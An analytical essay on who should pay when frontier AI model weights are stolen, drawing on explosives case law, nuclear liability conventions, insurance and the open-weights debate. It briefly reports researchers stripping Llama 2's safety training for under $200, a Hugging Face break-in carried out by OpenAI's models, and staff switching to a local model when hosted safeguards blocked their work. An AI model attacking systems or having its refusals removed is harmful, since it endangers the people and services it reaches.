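On 7 December 1973, about 80,000 pounds of explosives blew up in a storage building north of Anchorage, Alaska, damaging some buildings more than two miles away. Four young men had broken in and set a charge, apparently to hide their theft of explosives there a day or two earlier. Yukon Equipment operated the building for DuPont, which leased it from the federal government. The building stood on land reserved for explosives, more than 3,800 feet from the nearest building used for anything else, and apparently complied with federal rules.

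DuPont, the victim in the Texas case about aerial photographs, was a defendant in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.* (1978). The Supreme Court of Alaska held DuPont and Yukon Equipment liable for the damage without asking whether either had been careless.

The companies argued that the thieves' crime was a superseding cause. The court would have accepted this only if the crime had been highly extraordinary. It wasn't, because thieves do sometimes destroy a building to hide a theft, and intruders had already broken into the companies' stores at least six times. An explosion at the site was also the kind of harm that makes storing explosives dangerous. The court thought the loss should fall on the businesses that created the danger for their own benefit, not on people whose only connection with the business was the damage they suffered.

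A developer also creates a danger for its own benefit, so the court's view of who should bear the loss applies equally well to stolen weights. Its point about the kind of harm applies less well, because explosives can go off where they are stored, while weights in a data centre hurt nobody until someone copies them and runs them elsewhere. A closer comparison is a thief who takes dynamite to another city and blows up a bank, and the court did not have to decide who would pay for that.

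### Is storing weights abnormally dangerous?

The Alaska court treated strict liability for explosives as settled, because judges had been imposing it for more than a century. For newer dangers, many American courts consider six factors from the *Restatement (Second)*, not all of which have to be present. The table applies these factors to the weights of a frontier model that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction.

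| Factor | For strict liability | Against strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Powerful states may want the weights, and developers cannot reliably keep them out | There is no confirmed public theft of a frontier model's weights, and few thefts may lead to an attack |
| Great harm if it happens | An attack could kill thousands | A thief may use the copy only to compete or to do research |
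| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible | Reasonable care can stop most thieves |
| Not in common use | Only a few companies hold such weights | Other developers may soon match the model and publish theirs |
| Unsuitable location | A thief can use the copy anywhere, so moving the data centre protects nobody | No location is especially unsuitable |
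| Danger outweighs value to the community | A narrow biological model may have few users | A general-purpose model may be useful to millions |

The strongest arguments for strict liability are the size of the harm and the limits of reasonable care. Weil uses both in *Your AI Breaks It?*, where he compares frontier AI with blasting and keeping a pet tiger, activities that put other people at serious risk however carefully they are done. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil also thinks negligence cannot deal with dangers that no known precaution would prevent, because a court cannot identify anything the developer should have done differently. Theft by a leading intelligence agency may be such a danger.

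Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find it careless to undertake an activity at all. He cites a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, in which Lord Reid said that if cricket could not be played on a ground without substantial risk, it should not be played there. A jury could likewise decide that nobody should keep a model that cannot be stored safely. He concedes that judges sometimes stop juries from condemning a whole activity, but doubts that they would do so for the release of a dangerous AI system. They might be more hesitant to let a jury condemn storage, which every developer of closed models has to do.

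He also objects to strict liability on several grounds. The danger must come from the activity itself, and courts have generally refused to apply the rule to people who sell guns, because a gun becomes dangerous when someone misuses it, which could also be said of weights. Under the newer *Restatement (Third)*, an activity in common use cannot be abnormally dangerous, and Ramakrishnan expects models with dangerous abilities to become common. An injured person might therefore have a strong claim over a theft in 2026 but a weak one over an identical theft in 2030.

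His broader objection is that developers do not receive all the benefits of their models, so they would be too cautious if they had to pay for all the harm. For example, a developer liable for every misuse might make its model refuse to write code that most people would use innocently. This is a good argument against strict liability for what customers do, but a weaker one against strict liability for theft. The public gains little from a thief's copy, and refusing customers' requests would not prevent theft. Strict liability for theft would mainly make it more expensive to keep dangerous weights. That could discourage some useful research, but it would also give a developer a reason to delete a retired model it no longer needed, even if its security was already reasonable.

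Legislatures could adopt such a rule without waiting for the courts. The Legal Priorities Project, a research organisation, has recommended strict liability for malicious use of systems copied without permission, according to *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that compares frontier AI to storing explosives. The bill would make developers strictly liable if their models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused $1 billion of property damage. The summary doesn't mention theft, although the phrase "all catastrophic harm caused by its model" seems broad enough to include harm done with stolen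 weights.

The bill would cover companies that train or control frontier models, which should include the buyer of a bankrupt developer's weights. It exempts infrastructure providers, so a cloud company that lost a customer's weights would face only existing law. A developer that published its weights would remain strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. Without this rule, strict liability for theft could give developers a reason to publish dangerous models.

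### How nuclear law divides the loss

Nuclear law establishes who pays for an accident before one happens. Under the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage, signed in 1963, the operator of a nuclear installation is liable for damage caused by its material, even if the operator took every care. If the material is stolen, the operator remains liable until another operator takes it over. The original text allows claims over stolen material for up to 10 years after an accident, but no more than 20 years after the theft.

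In exchange, a country may cap what the operator owes. Under a 1997 amendment, the cap must normally be at least 300 million special drawing rights (an International Monetary Fund unit), a little over $400 million. The operator must carry insurance or similar security, and if this falls short, the state pays the rest up to the cap. Any compensation above the cap is up to the victims' government.

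The United States has its own system under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each large reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute, so they partly insure one another. Their contributions bring the total available to about $16 billion.

If a government applied the Vienna Convention's nuclear liability rules to AI, a developer would have to compensate victims even if a foreign intelligence agency had stolen its weights. The convention exempts operators only from damage directly due to armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection, and a secret theft in peacetime would not normally qualify. Victims would not have to prove that better security would have prevented the theft, a requirement that could defeat a negligence claim. But if liability were capped at $400 million, the developer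 would have to pay at most 0.4% of a $100 billion loss.

Another American rule, 10 CFR 50.13, would favour the developer. Since 1967, companies applying for a reactor licence have not had to design specific protections against attacks by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The rule leaves defence against foreign enemies to the government. It doesn't cover compensation for victims if that defence fails.

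An equivalent rule for AI would excuse developers from building SL4 or SL5 protections against foreign states. If courts used the rule to define reasonable care, people harmed after a theft by a foreign government would probably lose a negligence claim against the developer. They couldn't realistically sue the foreign government either, so they would bear the loss unless their own government paid. Such a rule would be fair only if the government took over the defence, as Nevo proposes for the most important models, or compensated the victims when the defence failed.

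### A firm cannot pay more than it has

Even under unlimited liability, a developer can't pay more than it has. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has assets of $20 billion, and a theft would cost $100 billion in total. The developer would go bankrupt long before it had paid that much, so it has no financial reason to treat a $100 billion disaster as worse than a $20 billion one.

If the loss in Gordon and Loeb's formula is $20 billion, then vaL = 0.2 × 0.1 × 20,000 = 400, with the loss in millions of dollars. The developer's best spend is (√400 − 1) / 0.1, or $190 million, which leaves a 0.2 / √400, or 1%, chance of theft.

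The limit matters even more if victims often fail to trace attacks to the stolen model. Suppose the developer expects to lose all its assets to a successful claim in only one theft out of ten, and to lose just the $1 billion it would lose anyway in each of the other nine. Its average loss per theft is then $2.9 billion.

| What the developer stands to lose from a theft | Best spend for the developer | Remaining chance of theft | Expected loss to everyone that remains |
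|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own loss, $1 billion | $35 million | 4.5% | $4.5 billion |
| All its assets, but in only one theft out of ten: $2.9 billion on average | $66 million | 2.6% | $2.6 billion |
| All its assets after every theft, $20 billion | $190 million | 1% | $1 billion |
| Everyone's loss, $100 billion | $437 million | 0.45% | $450 million |

Liability capped at $20 billion would therefore achieve much more than the small fines in the state laws, but only if victims could usually prove their claims. Strict liability would make little difference to a laboratory with a dangerous biological model and $50 million in assets, because a potential loss of that size doesn't justify any extra security in the example. A large company might also try to limit its losses by putting its weights in a subsidiary that owns little else, although courts sometimes make a parent company pay when it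 abuses this arrangement.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability when a disaster could bankrupt the developer. If damages exceed everything the developer owns, extra precautions can't reduce what it pays under strict liability, but under negligence they may lead a jury to find that it owes nothing.

He is right up to a point. In the example, a developer that ignored the legal standard would do best to spend $190 million on security and accept a 1% chance of losing $20 billion, for a total expected cost of $390 million. If courts required $380 million of security, complying would cost slightly less than $390 million, even counting the remaining risk to the developer's own $1 billion. The developer would therefore comply, and the chance of theft would fall to about 0.5%. But if courts required the full $437 million, the developer would save money by spending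 only $190 million and risking bankruptcy, so a standard somewhat below the ideal $437 million would protect the public better.

Ramakrishnan's own figures show the same problem. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause $200 billion of harm. It can reduce the chance of disaster to 1% by spending $10 million, to 0.5% by spending $50 million, or to 0.1% by spending $200 million. He says negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to choose either of the more expensive options. But the cheapest option has an expected cost of only $60 million, made up of the $10 million it spends and $50 million for the 1% chance of losing its $5 billion. Escaping liability could therefore justify spending $50 million, but never $200 million.

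Developers could share liability, as American nuclear reactor owners do. If five developers each promised up to $20 billion after a theft from any one of them, victims could recover the full $100 billion. A careless developer whose weights were stolen would still pay only $20 billion, so under the formula it would still spend $190 million on security. But the other four would have a strong reason to inspect its security, and they would have more technical knowledge than most regulators.

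### What insurance can add

Insurance can also pay victims more than the developer could alone. Its effect on security depends on how the insurer sets the price. Suppose a policy pays $20 billion after a theft. The expected payout is about $890 million a year for a developer that spends $35 million on security and has a 4.5% chance of theft, and $200 million for one that spends $190 million and has a 1% chance. If premiums reflected this difference, the first developer could lower its premium by about $690 million by spending another $155 million on security. If the insurer charged everyone the same, the developer would have little reason to protect more than its own $1 billion.

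Insurers would struggle to price the risk accurately, because they have almost no past thefts to learn from and RAND's security levels don't come with probabilities. Potential claims are also very large for the market. Munich Re, a reinsurer, estimated that companies worldwide paid about $15 billion in cyber insurance premiums in 2024, so a $100 billion claim would exceed six years of premiums at that rate.

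A developer with $20 billion in assets has no commercial reason to buy $100 billion of liability insurance, since the extra $80 billion would protect only the victims. Nuclear operators carry insurance because the law requires it, and AI developers would probably need a similar requirement. Without one, a commercial owner might insure its equipment, lost revenue and legal costs but not harm to outsiders, who could then recover only what the owner could pay itself.

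Insurance is least dependable when a foreign government steals the weights. Most policies exclude war, but insurers have struggled to apply that exclusion to cyberattacks. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion for damage from NotPetya, malicious software that the US government attributed to Russia's military. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court held that the war exclusions in Merck's property policies did not apply, because the attack was too far removed from military action.

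Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required insurers in its market to clearly exclude from standalone cyber policies any losses from state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security. A quiet theft of weights might not do either at the time, but an attack that a foreign government later carried out with the stolen model could easily do both. The insurer and the developer would then have to argue over whether the exclusion applied.

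That would leave a gap in cover where the public most needs it. A government could fill the gap by insuring developers, much as the US government has shared the cost of insured terrorism losses since 2002. Charging careless developers higher premiums would give them a commercial reason to defend against foreign spies. Free cover would compensate victims but give developers even less reason to keep spies out.

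## Is hazardous material the right comparison?

Judges and lawmakers deciding who should pay when model weights are stolen would probably look to the rules for explosives, anthrax and nuclear fuel. Theft of weights, like theft of those materials, can badly hurt outsiders, but weights differ from them in ways that affect how much protection they need.

| Difference | Hazardous material | Model weights | Argues for |
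|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a theft | Something is missing from the store | The original stays in place | Stricter protection |
| Getting it back | Police can sometimes recover it | Nobody can recall a copy | Stricter |
| Using it | An explosion uses up the explosive | One copy can serve any number of attacks | Stricter |
| Changing it | The danger is largely fixed | Further training can add skills and remove refusals | Stricter |
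| Taking part of it | Half a store of explosives is still dangerous | Half a file is probably useless | Looser, if the holder can interrupt a slow copy |
| What else the attacker needs | Explosives need little besides a detonator | Computing power, and for many weapons also materials and laboratory skill | Looser |
| Substitutes | Enriched uranium is very hard to make | Other developers may match the model within months | Looser, once an equivalent is public |
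| Ordinary uses | Some, such as mining | Many, and mostly beneficial | Looser limits on use, but not on theft |

The owner of an explosives store can check for theft by counting the stock. American law requires the owner to report a loss within 24 hours of discovering it, whether or not the explosives have hurt anyone. Copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so a developer can't detect theft by inspecting them and has to catch the copying as it happens. This makes a prompt report of any theft the developer does notice more valuable, yet the American state laws do not require one until an injury has occurred.

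Police who seize a stolen copy of a model's weights can't tell whether the thief made others. A developer should therefore put more of its effort into preventing theft, and less into pursuing thieves, than the owner of an explosives store would.

A model can also become more dangerous after it leaves its developer. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), cites researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. It also quotes a warning about Evo, a DNA model that somebody had trained further on the protein shells of human-infecting viruses within a month of its release. Those viruses are mostly harmless, and doctors use them in gene therapy, but the same method could restore dangerous knowledge that a developer had left out.

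Some thieves still lack the computing power to run a stolen model, though fewer than before. Muffett, in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, writes that people now run models with 671 billion weights on $1,500 PCs. Such a machine is presumably slow, so it would suit one patient person better than a gang running thousands of AI agents.

As long as a dangerous model has no public equivalent, these differences justify guarding it more strictly than explosives, because one unnoticed theft could supply attackers for years. Most of the reason for this stricter protection disappears once anyone can download an equivalent, whereas every stolen tonne of explosives adds to the amount that criminals can use.

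A pathogen is a closer comparison, because a thief can take a drop from a laboratory without visibly reducing its stock, then grow as much as he likes.

### Resilience or non-proliferation?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject nuclear-style non-proliferation for AI, by which they mean limiting how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open weights. They think this is infeasible because the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread, states can easily afford the training, and criminals will ignore licences. They also argue that enforcement would have to become more intrusive as training becomes cheaper.

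They also think non-proliferation would leave society fragile. If thousands of products depend on a few models, one flaw can expose them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. People who rely on secrecy may also neglect other defences and be unprotected when weights leak.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, which means limiting the damage from attacks and preparing for sudden changes, including the theft of closed weights. They recommend early warning systems, help for defenders who want to use AI, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers. They also favour open releases, but more cautiously, because such releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if anyone built one.

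A 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that nuclear non-proliferation took a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and the essay argues that restrictions can delay proliferation by a few months at most. It adds that programs far better than people at finding some software flaws have been freely available for years, and that defenders made them standard tools.

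Most of this argument is about governments stopping people from building or publishing models, so it gives a developer no reason to guard its own weights badly. A delay of a few months can also be valuable if defenders use it, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They expect hospitals, schools and power grids to be at real risk.

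Resilience is least convincing as a substitute for secrecy when the threat is biological. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that defensive technology can keep up, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers human extinction the default outcome of building superintelligent AI soon, but this argument doesn't depend on that view. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly worries that capable models might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

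Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who never use AI. The disagreement is largely about whether those controls would still stop someone with a model's help. If Amodei is right about the materials, few barriers would remain after the weights were stolen.

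Society also has to build resilience before it can rely on it. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the American government's record as underwhelming, partly because resilience requires many agencies and organisations to act together. Until they do, society has more reason to guard dangerous weights.

### The July letter and the Hugging Face attack

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, there were reports that American officials might restrict Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. Nvidia and Microsoft led the letter, according to Fortune (2026). CBS News reported that more than 70 companies had signed, and by 3 August there were more than 270 signatories, including companies and other organisations.

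The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they still oppose a ban. They argue that open weights make AI cheaper, strengthen competition and let customers keep control of their data. They also say defenders need models comparable to attackers' models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

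Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives them a good example, describing how the company investigated a recent break-in by OpenAI's models. Its staff first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but those companies' safeguards blocked the real attack commands and malicious code that the staff had to submit. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. It helped them analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. None of the attackers' data, or the passwords and keys it referenced, left the company.

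"Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. His business depends on open models, but the difficulty he described was real. The attack came from closed models, so it also supports the letter's warning that such models can fail. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the attack counts against a "walled garden approach".

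The case for publishing weights is weaker for more dangerous models. Hugging Face needed help reading logs after an attack, and a model that was already public could provide it. The company says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A provider could deal with a hosted model's refusals to help with security work by approving security teams in advance, but it couldn't easily let customers keep their data on their own machines without giving them the weights.

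Amodei replied to the letter three days after it appeared. He agreed that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good, but disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wants developers to test sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Such tests would answer the question better than a general belief in openness or secrecy, provided they include the work of defenders as well as attackers.

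### What Washington has said since 2024

In 2024, NTIA considered how much risk open weights add beyond that from closed models and the internet. It recommended that the government leave published weights unrestricted for now, watch for new evidence and be ready to act. It said no model then, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet. Developers' later precautions suggest that they no longer assume this about their best models.

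President Trump rescinded his predecessor's main order on AI in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged open-weight models. In June 2026, however, the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. Anthropic couldn't practically enforce a nationality rule on a shared online service, so it switched both models off worldwide.

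That order restricted the use of models whose weights Anthropic had never published. The measure under discussion in July would have stopped American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei objected that it would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological weapons, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to carry out such attacks. The government has thus encouraged open weights in general while considering restrictions based on a model's abilities or country of origin. Only the restrictions based on abilities clearly follow from the public-safety reason.

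### How to tell caution from self-interest

Anthropic did not sign the July letter, and critics accused it of using safety to protect its business. The investor Bill Gurley wrote that open weights compete with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy", according to The Next Web. Amodei denied this in his reply and said Anthropic had never advocated a ban. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) also reports the reply.

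Motives are hard to prove, but a company's behaviour provides some evidence, particularly where caution costs it money.

| What to check | Evidence of sincere concern | Evidence of self-interest |
|---|---|---|
| Its own dangerous models | It gives up revenue to withhold them | It finds danger mainly in models that rivals give away |
| The rules it supports | They restrict its own models, and some help its rivals | They mostly burden its rivals |
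| Its harmless models | It publishes the weights, or admits that it keeps them secret for business reasons | It says it keeps them secret for safety |
| Its claims of danger | It lets independent experts test them, and says what result would change its mind | It expects others to take its word |
| Its security spending | It guards dangerous models that earn nothing | It guards only the models that earn money |

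Anthropic's record is mixed. It gave up sales by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban that would have protected American developers from Chinese competition, and he wants open and closed models to undergo the same tests.

On the other hand, Amodei supports tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against distillation, both of which would slow Anthropic's rivals. A large company can also afford mandatory tests more easily than a small one, although his proposal would exempt less capable models. CBS News lists OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind among the companies that offer open-weight models, but not Anthropic. If harmless open models are a public good, as Amodei says, safety alone can't explain Anthropic's absence from that list.

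In June, Anthropic also had to argue against restrictions, saying that competitors' models already offered the ability that had worried the government. A developer of open weights could make the same marginal-risk argument. One real difference, as The Next Web points out, is that Anthropic wanted to keep selling a model it could still control.

The letter's signatories have interests too. The State of AI notes that Nvidia would sell more processors if thousands of companies ran their own models. But a claim can be true even if it benefits the people making it, so evidence about motives can't replace testing the model. Motives matter most when outsiders can't test the model themselves.

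### Scrutiny and concentrated power

Closed weights make such tests harder because independent researchers depend on whatever access the developer allows. With published weights, they can look for flaws, study how a model works and check its developer's claims. NTIA considered access to weights necessary for most useful testing, though not sufficient for the most thorough kind.

A developer could let auditors examine the weights at a secure site, with the model's safeguards switched off, without giving them a copy. But if the developer chooses the auditors and can end their access after an embarrassing result, they provide little independent scrutiny. A law could let someone else choose the auditors and could protect their right to publish their findings, apart from details that would help an attacker.

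Public safety also doesn't justify keeping everything secret. A thief may benefit from a network diagram, but not from knowing that a company failed a security audit six months ago and has since fixed the problem. A company protecting its reputation would want to hide both.

Audits don't solve the problem of concentrated power. Even if a few companies hold their weights safely and answer auditors honestly, they still decide who can use the most capable models and at what price. A government that took over their weights would have even more power. Barnett and Scher favour much stricter control of AI than exists today, yet they warn that a national AI project could lead to authoritarian power grabs. They rate such a project as low-risk for misuse but high-risk for locking in a harmful political order.

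Competition law, guaranteed access for researchers and shared public control could reduce the power that comes from exclusive control of a model, without making dangerous weights public. But none of these would give outsiders as much freedom as having their own copy. People who worry more about domination by a company or government than about terrorism can therefore reasonably accept more openness, even if they agree with others about what the model can do.

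### Are weights protected speech?

A ban on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged export rules that stopped him from sharing an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled for him because programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled. Other courts have still followed the panel's reasoning.

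Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that even an expert can't understand an idea by reading a model's billions of numbers, because weights serve mainly as instructions to a machine. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise regard distributing weights as conduct rather than speech.

Paradis (2024) disagrees in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. Digital pictures are also unreadable until software decodes them, and a language model reflects its makers' choice of training text. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. He concludes that courts should apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly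 tailored to a compelling interest.

Whether the First Amendment protects AI was still disputed in 2026. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticises one of the first judges to consider the issue, who doubted that a language model's outputs were speech. Even if weights are speech, preventing mass deaths would surely be a compelling interest, so the dispute would be about whether the restriction was narrow enough. A rule based on tests for a specific dangerous ability would be easier to defend than one based on a model's size. A licensing system would probably also need clear criteria, quick decisions and court review.

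Paradis limits his argument to language models. He assumes that a model of protein folding has only the protection given to scientific data. A narrow biological model might therefore be easier to regulate than a chatbot, which would suit the public-safety reason for protecting weights.

None of this gives anyone a right to steal weights, and requiring an owner to secure them doesn't restrict its speech if it wants to keep them secret. But someone who received a stolen copy and took no part in the theft might claim a right to publish it. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded telephone call, because he hadn't made the recording and the call concerned a public issue. A court might well refuse to extend that ruling to a dangerous model, and it would have less reason to consider extending it if weights weren't speech.

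### Between closed and open

Developers have options between total secrecy and publication. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of access that depend on a model's risks and on evidence that it is safe. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) likewise treat openness as a choice about each component of an AI system. For example, a company might publish its training code or test results but keep the weights private. The table lists some of the options for the model itself.

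| Form of access | What outsiders can do | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Online service for vetted users | Use the model for approved work | Yes |
| Online service for everyone | Use the model within its safeguards | Yes |
| Weights at a secure site | Examine the model and switch off safeguards | Yes, if no copy leaves |
| Copies for approved organisations | Run and modify the model privately | Only if every recipient cooperates and none has leaked it |
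| Published weights | Run, modify and share the model freely | No |

The biggest increase in risk comes when copies leave the developer's control, as Meta found when LLaMA leaked. Legal conditions give the developer little control over those copies. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open models even though the licence prohibited military use.

A developer can publish a closed model later but can't take back one it has published, so it may be worth waiting for more tests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that publication would benefit the public by $100 million a month, and there is a 1% chance that the model has an undiscovered ability whose release would cause $50 billion of harm. Three months of testing would find that ability nine times out of ten. Waiting would cost $300 million and prevent $450 million of expected harm, so the developer should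 wait. If the chance of such an ability were below about 0.67%, the developer should publish immediately.

The calculation changes if other developers don't wait. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's agreement. He thinks agreement may be possible on biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten China too.
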